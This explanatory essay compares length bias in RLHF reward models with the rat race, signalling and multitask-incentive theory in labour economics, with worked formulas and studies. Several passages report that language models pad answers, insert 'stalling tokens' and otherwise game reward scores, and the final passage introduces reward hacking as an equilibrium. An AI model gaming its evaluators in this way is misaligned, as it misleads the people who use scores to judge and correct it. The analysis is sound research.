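# Length bias in reward models and the economics of working long hours

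## How reward models are trained, and what counts as visible effort

A reward model is a program that reads a question and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Researchers build reward models because a computer has no formula for checking much of what people want from a language model, such as a clear explanation or a tactful reply. People compare answers, and the reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Researchers then train a language model further, using the reward model's scores as the target. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. One of its best-known faults is length bias. Many reward models have given long answers higher scores than their quality justified, and the language models trained on those scores became wordier.

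Labour economists have long studied a similar pattern among people. An employer may find it hard to judge a lawyer's brief or an engineer's design, but can easily see the hours spent on it, and so uses those hours to decide whom to promote. Employees know this and stay later than the extra work is worth. In one well-known model, the rat race, long hours persist because they help employers distinguish between workers whose commitment they cannot observe. A rater who cannot easily tell which of two answers is better is in a similar position, and a padded answer resembles extra hours at work. The mechanism may not be the same, however, because it is not obvious what a language model gives up by writing an extra paragraph. This affects whether workplace remedies, such as paying for output, discounting hours or capping them, would also work on reward models.

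### From a rater's choice to a score

In an example prompt, a traveller asks how long a train journey lasts if the train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. One correct answer reads "Two hours and 35 minutes." Another correct answer runs to ninety words. It restates the question under a heading, gives the same total, explains that a journey lasts from departure to arrival, and repeats the total in a closing summary.

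Such answers usually come from a language model already trained to imitate good answers written by people. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for the imitation stage, 33,000 for comparisons between answers, and 31,000 for the final optimisation stage. Developers can repeat the last two stages with new comparisons of the newest model's answers.

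In the comparison stage, a rater sees the prompt with both answers and picks the better one. Some interfaces offer a finer scale, with up to eight steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better". But Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. The resulting data doesn't include the reason for the choice, so a rater who picked the long train answer because it looked thorough and a rater who clicked the wrong button produce the same record. The choices are also noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Their hired raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

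To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B for prompt x:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here r(x, A) is the score of answer A, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. If the short train answer scores 1.0 and the long one 1.5, the formula gives a probability of σ(0.5), about 62%, that a rater picks the long one.

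The reward model itself is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters to make the following loss small, on average, over all the comparisons:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\text{rejected})\big)$$

The loss on this pair is about 0.47 if the rater picked the long answer and about 0.97 if the rater picked the short one. In the second case, the adjustment narrows or reverses the gap.

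The loss has no term for length, but length can still affect the scores through the raters' choices. Suppose raters pick the longer answer in 60% of pairs whose answers are otherwise equally good. The scores that best fit those choices put the longer answer ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, whatever the raters' reasons. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not help, as *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) stresses. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same 0.4.

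### From a score to a trained policy

The scores now become a target. Researchers call the language model under training the policy, and treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

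The symbol π stands for the policy, D for the collection of training prompts, x for a prompt and y for an answer. The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second term, the KL penalty, compares the policy with a reference model, π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_KL, is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. The number β sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

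Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It helps prevent the policy from collapsing to a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason applies to length, because a reward model trained on hundred-word answers has little basis for scoring a two-thousand-word one. Lambert reports that many recent projects that train reasoning with automatic checks switch the penalty off.

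The objective has an exact solution, and it shows what a small tilt in the scores can do. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. It follows that the odds of the long train answer against the short one grow by a factor of e raised to the score gap divided by β. With a gap of 0.5 and β at 0.1, the factor is e^5, about 148. If the reference model gave the short answer ten times as often as the long one, the ideal policy would give the long one about fifteen times as often as the short. A β of 0.1 is not extreme: Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used 0.04 as the standard setting in their experiments on length. A real training run moves towards the optimum in small steps and may stop well short of it, so nobody should read the factor of 148 as a forecast.

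Several methods optimise this objective or something close to it. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which InstructGPT used, the policy writes answers and the reward model scores them. The update then raises the probability of answers that score higher than a second network predicted and lowers the probability of those that score lower. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set ratio in one round.

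Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does not use the second network. It draws a group of answers to the same prompt and calculates how many standard deviations each answer's reward is above or below the group's average. The long train answer becomes more probable whenever its reward is above that average.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. The best policy can be written as an exact function of the reward, so DPO inverts that function and uses β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] in place of the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. Any bias towards length in the choices is then trained directly into the policy.

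Best-of-N selection changes no parameters. The language model writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. If the two train answers were the only candidates, the traveller would always get the ninety-word answer.

### Length, verbosity, length bias and visible effort

Discussions of wordy chatbots tend to conflate several things. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), on the use of language models to grade answers, treats "length bias" and "verbosity bias" as synonyms. A comparison with working hours requires finer distinctions.

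Length is the number of words or tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Verbosity is the part of that length that adds nothing for the reader, so a long contract can be less verbose than a twenty-word answer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which presents a benchmark for needless words, cites earlier evidence that models often write more than necessary even when users ask them to be concise. Ouyang and colleagues listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's remaining faults.

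Length bias is the part of the extra score a reward model gives longer answers that their quality does not justify. The long train answer gives the traveller no information that the short one leaves out, so its entire lead of 0.5 is bias. If the traveller would prefer the short answer, the bias is larger than 0.5, because the long one should score lower.

Most pairs are less clean, so a correlation between length and reward does not by itself show bias. Suppose a student asks for the causes of the First World War, and a scorer counts only correct, relevant causes. Longer answers will score higher on average because it takes words to state a cause, but padding an answer with repetition won't change its score. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) formalizes this by splitting perceived quality into desirability, which covers things like consistency and does not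 depend on length, and information mass, which tends to grow with length. Singhal and colleagues, who are critical of length-driven training, grant that length "may be a legitimate feature to optimize for" where it brings more information.

The summarisation experiment shows how hard the two are to separate in practice. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length, but their trained models still learned to write longer summaries. When the researchers adjusted for length, raters' preference for the models' summaries over the human-written ones fell by about five percentage points, to roughly 65% for the larger model. Length therefore accounted for some of the preference, but raters also gave the trained models especially high marks for coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary kept, and longer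 summaries have room for more of it. The adjustment does not show how much of the five-point drop was due to bias and how much to fuller coverage.

A better test changes only the length of an answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with grade-school mathematics problems in *One Bias After Another*. For each problem, they took a correct answer (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words), and had a language model lengthen the correct answer to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should pick the correct answer equally often at either length. An older reward model picked it more often in the longer version, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, picked it less often.

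Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the reward must stay the same if the answer had been any other length. Taken literally, this requires a scorer to ignore length even where cutting words also cuts content, and they concede that it is hardly possible to write a fifty-word answer that matches a hundred-word one in everything but length. Fein and colleagues hold correctness fixed and do not require neutrality towards length in general, which is closer to the meaning of "beyond what quality earns". A weakness of their standard is that a judge may be reacting to fluency or style, which *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* warns may change even when a rewrite adds no information.

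*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias without rewriting answers. It takes a judge's accuracy on pairs where the correct answer is longer and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the correct answer is shorter. A judge that is right 80% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second has a length bias of 20 points. The measure is easy to compute, but the questions in the two groups may also differ in difficulty.

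Visible effort, the widest of these terms, covers any feature of an answer that suggests someone or something worked on it, whether or not the work made the answer better. Such features include length, headings, bullet points, displayed reasoning and even the wait before the reply. Hours at a desk are visible effort in the same sense. Lambert calls much of this "chattiness" and compares answers to one question from two versions of the same model. The version with preference training gives similar information to the version without it, but uses more words and far more numbered points and bold type. Citations, figures and technical vocabulary are also visible effort. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, language models used as graders favour such details and can fail to check whether they are true.

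*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes "stalling tokens", a kind of filler in the displayed reasoning of recent models, and reports a strong length bias in reward models that score reasoning step by step. Lambert remarks that users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast, but a standard reward model receives only the text of the prompt and the answer, so a delay cannot raise the score it gives.

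Visible effort can also be useful. If the long train answer had included the steps of the sum, two hours to 16:10 and another 35 minutes to 16:45, the traveller could have checked it, and the answer would have deserved some of its extra reward.

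## The rat race: why hours exceed the efficient level

Unlike the worked steps of a sum, a timesheet gives an employer no way to check the result. Economists explain why hours still matter to employers by starting with differences between workers that employers cannot see.

### Signals that cost some people more than others

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, described hiring as a kind of lottery. An employer cannot observe an applicant's productivity before hiring and may take months to learn it afterward, so the employer has to judge applicants by their visible characteristics. Applicants cannot control some of these, such as age. Spence called the ones they can change at a cost "signals", and his main example is education. Applicants study if the higher wage covers the cost, whether or not they mean to communicate anything by it. Employers set wages based on how productive earlier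 recruits with the same education were.

His numerical example has two groups of workers, with productivities of 1 and 2. Education does not change their productivity. Getting y units of education costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least y* units has a productivity of 2 and everyone else has a productivity of 1, and pay accordingly. Everyone will then choose either no education or exactly y*, because extra study that stops short of y* or goes beyond it would not raise their pay.

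A less productive worker keeps 2 − y* by studying and 1 by not studying, and so doesn't study if y* is above 1. A more productive worker keeps 2 − y*/2 by studying, which is more than 1 as long as y* is below 2. With any threshold between 1 and 2, recruits turn out exactly as employers expected, so employers have no reason to change their beliefs. Economists call this a separating equilibrium because the two types act differently and no one gains by acting otherwise.

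The result depends on the difference in costs. If education cost both groups y, any threshold that kept out the less productive would keep out the more productive too. Economists now call the requirement single crossing, meaning that at every level of the signal, a little more of it must cost the more productive type less. The name refers to indifference curves, which join the combinations of signal and wage that a type likes equally well. A curve for one type crosses a curve for the other only once. Spence adds that the cost of a signal may fall with one ability and not with another, so the same signal can be informative for some jobs but not others.

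Sorting workers in this way can leave all of them worse off. At an education threshold of 1.5, the more productive keep 1.25 and the less productive keep 1. If employers ignored education and paid everyone the average, and the less productive made up a quarter of the population, everyone would get 1.75 without studying. A threshold of 1.1 would sort people just as well as 1.5 with less education. But employers who believe in 1.5 never meet an applicant with 1.1, so they never learn that the lower threshold would work.

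### The assembly line

Unlike education in this example, hours at work produce something, so some are worth working. The puzzle is why people work more than that. *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (Akerlof, 1976) explains this with an assembly line whose workers share the value of what they produce together. Suppose one worker makes twelve sound parts an hour and another makes eight. If the firm can count only the total, both are paid for ten, and the abler worker would gain by moving to a line with abler companions. Abler workers cannot prove their ability, but they can choose a faster line, which less able workers find too unpleasant to join. They accept a faster speed than they would otherwise choose because it keeps less able workers from sharing their output.

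A small example with hours in place of line speed shows the loss. One unit of work is, say, twenty hours a week, and it produces output worth 1. A worker who works h units receives h in pay, plus 2 if the employer believes the worker is diligent. The extra 2 reflects something the employer values apart from this week's output, such as needing less supervision. The fatigue and lost free time from h units are equivalent to losing h²/4 in pay for a diligent worker and h²/2 for anyone else. At any given hours, a little more work is half as burdensome for a diligent worker as for the others, so single crossing holds.

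Hours are efficient when the burden of a little more work on the worker equals what that work produces. Per unit of extra work, this burden is h/2 for a diligent worker, which reaches 1 at two units, and h for the others, which reaches 1 at one unit. If employers could recognise diligence directly, the diligent would work two units and keep 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, and the others would work one unit and keep 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

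But employers can see only hours, and two units are too few to show who is diligent. The table shows what each kind of worker keeps after subtracting the cost of the hours.

| Units worked | Diligent, believed diligent | Other, believed diligent | Other, not believed diligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 | −4 |

If two units were enough to earn the premium, the others would also work two units and keep 2, four times the 0.5 they get by working one unit and forgoing the premium. Imitation stops being worthwhile only when h + 2 − h²/2 falls to 0.5, which happens at three units. The diligent therefore work three units and keep 2.75. Their third unit costs them 1.25 and produces 1, and the 0.25 difference is lost without benefiting anyone. At twenty hours to a unit, they work sixty hours a week when forty would be efficient.

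A diligent worker can't escape the rat race alone, because anyone who cut back to two units would look like an imitator, lose the premium and keep only 1.

Competition prevents employers from ending the race by paying everyone the same average premium, whatever their hours. Suppose nine workers in ten are diligent, so that the average premium is 1.8. The diligent would then work their efficient two units and keep 2.8, and the others would keep 2.3, so both would be better off than in the race. A rival firm could then offer the full 2 to anyone willing to work two units. The diligent would move, since they would keep 3 there instead of 2.8. The others would stay, since imitating the diligent at the new firm would leave them with only 2. The first firm would be left paying 1.8 to workers who were not worth that premium. Once it stopped, those workers would start imitating the diligent, and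 the required hours would climb back to three.

Competition at least keeps the requirement from rising above three units. Diligent workers would accept a requirement of up to about 4.8 units rather than lose the premium, but a firm that asked for four, which leaves them with 2, would lose them to a firm that asked for three.

The waste depends on the size of the premium. With a premium of 0.5, the others stop imitating at two units, and nobody works too much. With a premium of 4.5, they stop only at four units, and each diligent worker loses 1 relative to direct recognition, four times as much as in the earlier example. *A Quantitative Rat-Race Theory of Labor Market Dynamics* (Glover, 2011) finds a similar effect in a model of the whole economy. When the least productive workers fall further behind, firms demand longer hours from everyone else, and many people work harder even as the market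 value of their time falls.

Like Spence's example, this one fails if long hours are equally burdensome for everyone. With a disutility of h²/4 for h units of work, the others would imitate the diligent up to about 4.8 units, the same point at which the diligent would give up, so long hours wouldn't distinguish the two groups.

### What two law firms looked for

Large law firms resemble Akerlof's line in that the partners share the firm's income. In *Rat Race Redux*, Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996) built a model around this income sharing and collected data from two such firms to test it. Junior lawyers, called associates, work for a salary for some years. The firm then either makes them partners or asks them to leave.

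Sharing income weakens the incentive to work hard after promotion. In a firm with fifty equal partners, a partner who brings in another $100,000 keeps $2,000 of it. The partners therefore want new colleagues who will work hard anyway because they mind long hours less than most people do. Associates know how much they mind long hours, but the firm does not, so the partners judge them by the hours they have billed to clients and promote those who have billed a lot.

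In the formal model, firms offer different combinations of hours and pay, and lawyers choose among them by how much they mind the work. Retiring partners sell their shares to the next generation, and shares in a firm full of hard workers sell for more. According to a summary by Barlevy and Neal, economists who explain the long hours differently, associates at every firm work more than the efficient number of hours. Partners work less than the efficient number because they share the returns.

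The researchers also surveyed partners and associates about what counts in promotion decisions. Bleakley (1997) reports in *Rat Race*, a short account for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, that partners put the quality of an associate's work first and willingness to work hard second. About a third of the partners regarded hours as a very important indicator of quality. Associates also thought hours were an important indicator of quality, but they considered hours the most important factor in promotion.

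The two rankings could both be accurate, although they look inconsistent and partners have a reason to tell a researcher that quality comes first. Bleakley notes that no partner has good information on every associate, and that groups within a firm campaign for their favourites. If twelve candidates all have supporters who praise their work, quality may matter most to the partners and still not settle the choice. Hours then decide it because everyone can agree on the figures.

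Long hours are mainly evidence of a trait of the person. An associate who has billed long hours for six years will probably keep working long hours as a partner, which matters to partners who will share income with that person for decades. Bleakley says the link with quality is much less clear. A contract that took forty hours to draft may be better than one that took twenty, or its author may have been slow. Spence's remark about abilities applies here, because how easily a lawyer bears long hours can indicate willingness to work but tell a client little about the contract. This distinction matters for the comparison with reward models because a rater is comparing two answers, not choosing a long-term colleague.

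### Would associates give up pay for time?

If the rat race explains the hours, associates should want to work fewer of them, even for less pay, as long as this doesn't make them look less committed. In the example, a diligent worker who drops from three units to two, gives up 1 in pay and keeps the premium ends up with 3 instead of 2.75.

*Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* (Strom, 2024) reports that more than half of the young law associates in a survey by the recruiting firm Major, Lindsey & Africa said they would trade some salary for fewer billable hours. In an online survey of 2,377 associates for ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, 84.2% were willing to earn less in return for a lower billable-hour requirement. This preference seems to be rare among American workers in general. Using the government's Current Population Survey from May 1985, Shank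 (1986) found that 8% would choose fewer hours for proportionately less pay, while about a quarter wanted more hours and more pay.

The gap between 8% and 84.2% overstates the difference because Shank's question specified a proportional cut in income, whereas an associate who agrees to "earn less" may have a small cut in mind. The magazine's survey was also unscientific, and tired associates may have been more eager to answer it. One Los Angeles lawyer, whose firm required 2,000 billable hours a year, told the magazine that most of the firm's recruits wanted top pay and engaging work.

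Questions of this kind have a more general problem. Johnson points out in *Fixed Costs and Hours Constraints* that a firm may be unable to offer fewer hours at the same hourly rate, because some costs of employing a person, such as training and office space, stay the same however long the person works. A firm that cut an associate's hours by a quarter might have to cut pay by a third to break even. The associate may truthfully say yes to a proportional cut in hours and pay, yet prefer the present job to any shorter one the firm could afford. The answer would then not be evidence of a rat race.

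Pay patterns fit the model somewhat better. Strom reports that firms typically require associates to bill between 1,800 and 2,000 hours a year, often pay a bonus for exceeding the threshold, and tie associates' pay closely to their hours. In a survey of more than 1,700 partners, bringing in clients and charging high rates predicted higher pay, but billable hours alone did not. Of partners who billed more than 2,400 hours, 77% were at least slightly satisfied with their pay, as were 74% of those who billed fewer than 1,500. This is roughly what one would expect if hours were a signal that firms no longer need once they have promoted an associate. But partners also produce things that are easier to measure, such as new business, and firms might reward these for that reason alone.

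### Overtime and its imitations

Outside the legal profession, unpaid overtime is a natural place to look for signalling, since the worker gets nothing for it at the time. But people who work longer also produce more, and an employer may reward them for the extra output alone.

Anger (2008), in *Overtime Work as a Signaling Device*, used differences in the standard working week to get around this. German unions and employers agree on its length, which varies by industry. Someone who works 42 hours therefore does five hours of overtime in an industry with a 37-hour week, but two in an industry with a 40-hour week. If later benefits depend on overtime as well as total hours, the overtime itself seems to be a signal to the employer. Using household survey data for 1993 to 2004, Anger found a positive signalling value for unpaid overtime among West German workers.

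The result did not hold in East Germany, where *An Empirical Test of the Signalling Value of Unpaid Work* (Anger, 2006), an earlier presentation of the research, reported a negative signal. The method also assumes that industries with a short agreed week don't differ in other ways that affect how they reward staff. And a positive signal does not show that people worked too much, since a signal can be informative without pushing hours past the efficient level.

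In all these models, workers actually work the hours they appear to work. Erin Reid's *Embracing, Passing, Revealing, and the Ideal Worker Image* (2015) reports a different situation at a consulting firm that expected its consultants to put work above everything else. Reid drew on 115 interviews, performance evaluations and turnover data. Some consultants embraced the expectation, and others openly departed from it. A third group quietly departed from it but let colleagues believe they were fully devoted, which Reid calls passing.

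*How Some Men in Business “Pass” as Ideal Workers*, an article from Boston University, Reid's university at the time, reports that some of the men who passed worked 50 or 60 hours a week at a firm that prized slavish devotion. They concentrated on local clients to avoid travel and made time for their families without announcing it. Most women at the firm seemed uncomfortable with the tactic.

The consultants in Reid's study found an easier way to seem devoted than working long hours. Long hours separate devoted workers from less willing ones because the less willing find them harder. But picking local clients and keeping quiet about a school play are no harder for less willing consultants, and may appeal to them more. An employer who judged consultants by how devoted they seemed therefore could not tell the two groups apart. Evidence from one firm cannot establish how common this is, but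 it suggests that employers who think they are observing hours are sometimes observing a reputation for working them.

A purer case appeared in 2026, when technology companies began to count how many tokens their staff used in AI systems. Munis (2026) reported in Fortune that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard that covered more than 85,000 staff and gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend". A month later, Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Amazon employees were running the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to inflate their counts and climb a leaderboard. Amazon said it would not use the figures in performance evaluations, but an employee quoted by the HR trade publication HCAMag said that managers were looking at them.

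Long hours are informative because they are harder for a lazy employee than for a diligent one. Token counts lack this property, because the employer pays for the tokens and either employee can set a program working on a pointless task with little effort. Once staff know that managers are watching, a high count may show that an employee likes competing on leaderboards, but it is poor evidence of willingness to work. By late July, ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) was reporting that companies had seen costs rise without a similar rise in productivity, and that the fad was reaching its limits.

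### Long hours as an audition

Barlevy and Neal (2017), in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*, argue that the last hours of the week, which are wasted in the rat-race model, can be worth working. New associates in their model have no private knowledge to signal, because all workers find a given task equally tiring and neither the associates nor the firm know who has the talent to be a partner. That talent includes the ability to build and keep relationships with valuable clients. The firm finds out who has it by giving associates work and seeing how they do.

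An associate who performs n tasks produces

$$(1 + \theta)\,n + \varepsilon$$

where θ is zero for a worker of low ability and some positive number for a worker of high ability, and ε is luck, which averages zero. Suppose θ is 0.5 for the talented and luck commonly moves output by about 2 in either direction. After two tasks, a talented associate is ahead of an untalented one by only 1 on average, and luck can easily hide that. After ten tasks the average lead is 5. A heavier workload makes talent easier to see, and Barlevy and Neal accordingly assume that firms identify more future partners when associates do more tasks.

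This information can be very valuable. A talented partner is much more productive than an experienced associate who is competent but unsuited to the role, and the model treats the losses from promoting someone without the talent as unlimited. The model also explains why firms dismiss people who do good work. An associate who turns out not to be partner material takes up a place the firm could use to try out someone new. The Landers model cannot explain this, because every associate in it becomes a partner and nobody leaves.

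Barlevy and Neal first work out how a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would assign the work, then describe a market that reaches the same result. Under that assignment, the effort an associate puts into the last hour may be worth more than the hour's output, because the hour also helps show who should become a partner. In the worked example, the third unit was wasteful because it took effort worth 1.25 and produced only 1. It would have been worth working if it had also added 0.5 by improving the choice of partners.

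Their evidence comes from lawyers with about ten years of experience who leave private practice or step off the partnership track within it. These lawyers cut their hours significantly, even though their hourly pay often rises. Most theories of how people choose their hours over a career don't easily explain this pattern. An audition explains it easily, because lawyers who have failed the audition can stop working the long hours it required. But a rat race explains it too, because a lawyer who is no longer a candidate for partner no longer needs to signal willingness to work. Effort can also decline over a career in Bengt Holmström's career-concerns model, where young workers exert extra effort to raise the output from which firms judge their ability.

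Surveys of preferred hours cannot distinguish a rat race from an efficient audition either. An associate in an efficient audition would still be glad to work less for less pay if the survey question assumed that this would not affect the chance of promotion. To tell the two apart, one would need to know what the firm is trying to learn. If the firm had another reliable way to learn how willing each associate was to work, it could end a rat race by cutting hours to the efficient level and still promote the same people, but in an audition it would still need the heavy workload to find out who had the talent to be a partner.

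## Signal jamming, multitask distortion and contests

In a rat race, long hours reveal something that workers know about themselves and employers do not. But workers can also put in long hours, or put effort into the wrong things, when they know no more about themselves than their employers do. Signal jamming, multitask distortion and contests can each cause this. They can look like a rat race from outside, but they work differently, and changes to an employer's rules affect them differently.

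### Effort that employers expect and workers still make

Bengt Holmström's career-concerns model begins with a young worker whose ability nobody knows, including the worker. Employers cannot see effort or write a contract that ties pay to output. They pay in advance what they expect the worker to produce, and base that expectation on past output, which is

$$y = \theta + e + \varepsilon$$

where θ is ability, e is effort and ε is luck, which averages zero. Effort adds the same amount to everyone's output, so, unlike the heavy workload in Barlevy and Neal's audition, it reveals nothing about who has talent.

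Employers see y and not its parts. They work out how much effort a worker in this position would choose, call it ê, and subtract it. The remainder is ability plus luck, so they move their estimate of the worker's ability only part of the way towards it. If ability and luck both follow normal distributions, the new estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid y] = (1-k)\,m + k\,(y - \hat e), \qquad k = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

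where m is average ability and k is the share of the variation in y − ê that comes from ability instead of luck.

The worker cannot change ê, which is only a belief in employers' heads. But one more unit of effort raises y by one and next year's pay by k. If c(e) is the cost of effort and δ is what a unit of next year's pay is worth today, the worker chooses e to make δke − c(e) as large as possible, which gives the first-order condition

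$$c'(e^*) = \delta k$$

Employers can solve this equation too, so ê equals e*. The remainder y − ê then averages m, so employers' estimates are right on average. The worker still makes the extra effort, even though it does not mislead employers.

Suppose average ability is 10, ability and luck vary equally (so k is 0.5), next year's pay counts as much as this year's, and effort e has a cost equivalent to e²/2 in pay. The worker exerts 0.5 units of effort, at a cost of 0.125. Average output is 10.5, and employers subtract 0.5 to estimate average ability correctly at 10. An average worker who made no effort would produce 10. Employers would still subtract 0.5, take the shortfall as a sign of low ability or bad luck, and lower their estimate to 9.75. The worker would save 0.125 in effort but lose 0.25 in pay. Economists call this signal jamming because the worker's hidden effort interferes with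 the output employers use to infer ability.

The worker in this example exerts too little effort. A unit of effort produces 1, so the efficient amount is 1, twice what the worker chooses. Barlevy and Neal point out that effort is excessive in a rat race but need not be in career-concerns models. A longer career can make it excessive. If the worker has three more years ahead, employers give first-year output a weight of a half in the second year, a third in the third and a quarter in the fourth, as they collect other evidence. These weights add up to about 1.08, so the worker exerts slightly more effort in the first year than is efficient. With only two years ahead they add up to 0.83, and effort is again too low. In *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, Heinsalu (2018) corrected some of the mathematics in Holmström's 1999 paper and found that its results stay qualitatively the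 same.

The same logic applies to effort that produces nothing. Suppose a teacher has noticed that students who know more write longer essays. Every student adds a page of padding, and the teacher, who expects this from experience, allows for it, so a student who doesn't pad seems to know less. Padding is no easier for students who know the subject, so they all pad equally and the teacher learns nothing from the extra page.

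### Paying for the part that shows

A school may want its teachers to teach basic skills, which a standardised test can measure, and to encourage curiosity and clear writing, which the test leaves out. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) used the dispute over paying teachers by test scores to explain what happens when an employer can measure only some parts of a job. Supporters of such pay expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the test did not cover. Some teachers cheated. Holmström and Milgrom cite one in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

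In a numerical version, a teacher puts in t₁ units of work on tested skills and t₂ on untested ones. The burden of this work to the teacher is

$$C(t_1,t_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}t_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}t_1t_2 - 3t_1 - 3t_2$$

The last two terms represent the satisfaction of teaching. Without it, nobody on a fixed salary would teach at all. The middle term means that time spent on one kind of work leaves the teacher more tired for the other. On a fixed salary, the teacher does 2 units of each.

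Now the school pays a bonus of 1.5 for each unit of tested teaching. The teacher moves to 4 units of tested teaching and 1 of untested. The bonus looks like a success because test scores rise and total work goes up from 4 units to 5, but the pupils may not benefit. If a unit of untested teaching is worth 2 to them and a unit of tested teaching is worth 1, they gain 2 from the extra tested teaching and lose 2 from the reduction in untested teaching, while the teacher's burden rises by 1.5.

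Holmström and Milgrom derive the best bonus for such a case:

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

B₁ and B₂ are the marginal values of tested and untested teaching. C₁₂ is how much doing more of one raises the marginal burden of the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly the marginal burden of each rises on its own. The denominator lowers the bonus when the test is noisy (σ²) and the teacher dislikes risk (r). In the example the numerator is 1 − 2 × 0.5, or zero, so the school should pay no bonus, even if the test measured basic skills perfectly. If untested teaching were worth 3, the school would do best to charge the teacher 0.5 for each unit of tested teaching. If the two kinds of teaching made each other easier, C₁₂ would be negative and a bonus would do more good than it does for a single task.

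The formula explains some contracts that otherwise look careless. Delays in kitchen remodeling are common and expensive, but homeowners seldom offer a bonus for finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often include one. Holmström and Milgrom attribute the difference to the fact that commercial buyers can specify and check quality. Homeowners care about courtesy and attention to detail, which they cannot write into a contract. If a builder can put effort into speed as easily as into detail, a bonus for speed shifts all of that effort away from detail, so a fixed price is better.

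They also mention magazines, which may pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a salary. They explain such pairs by arguing that an independent contractor owns something of lasting value that careless work would damage. For the freelance writer, this is presumably a good reputation with other editors. Someone with no such stake needs weaker incentives for the part of the work that is easy to count. Employers can also split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one person on strong incentives and the rest to another on a salary.

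This can go wrong even when the tasks are not separate. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, found that pay based on something other than the employer's actual objective generally fails to produce the best effort, even from workers who do not mind risk. The loss depends on how closely the measure tracks the objective. Suppose a firm pays a technical writer by the page. On routine manuals, a unit of effort adds two pages and is worth 1 to the firm. On difficult ones, it adds one page and is worth 2. Half the manuals are of each kind, so the page count matches the value of the effort on average.

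But it is wrong about every manual, and the writer knows whether each one is routine or difficult. If e units of effort cost e²/2, the writer should put 1 unit into a routine manual and 2 into a difficult one. At the best page rate the firm can set, 0.8, the writer puts 1.6 units into a routine manual and 0.8 into a difficult one. The firm and the writer together then gain an average of 0.8 per manual, compared with 1.25 at the right effort levels.

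### The multitask model applied to AI training

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use this theory to explain reward hacking, in which an AI system gets high scores without doing what its designers wanted. They start from five axioms that they think no alignment researcher should be able to deny. The quality of an answer has N dimensions, which evaluation reduces to a smaller number, K. The system responds to evaluation, since otherwise training would be pointless, and it divides limited effort among the dimensions.

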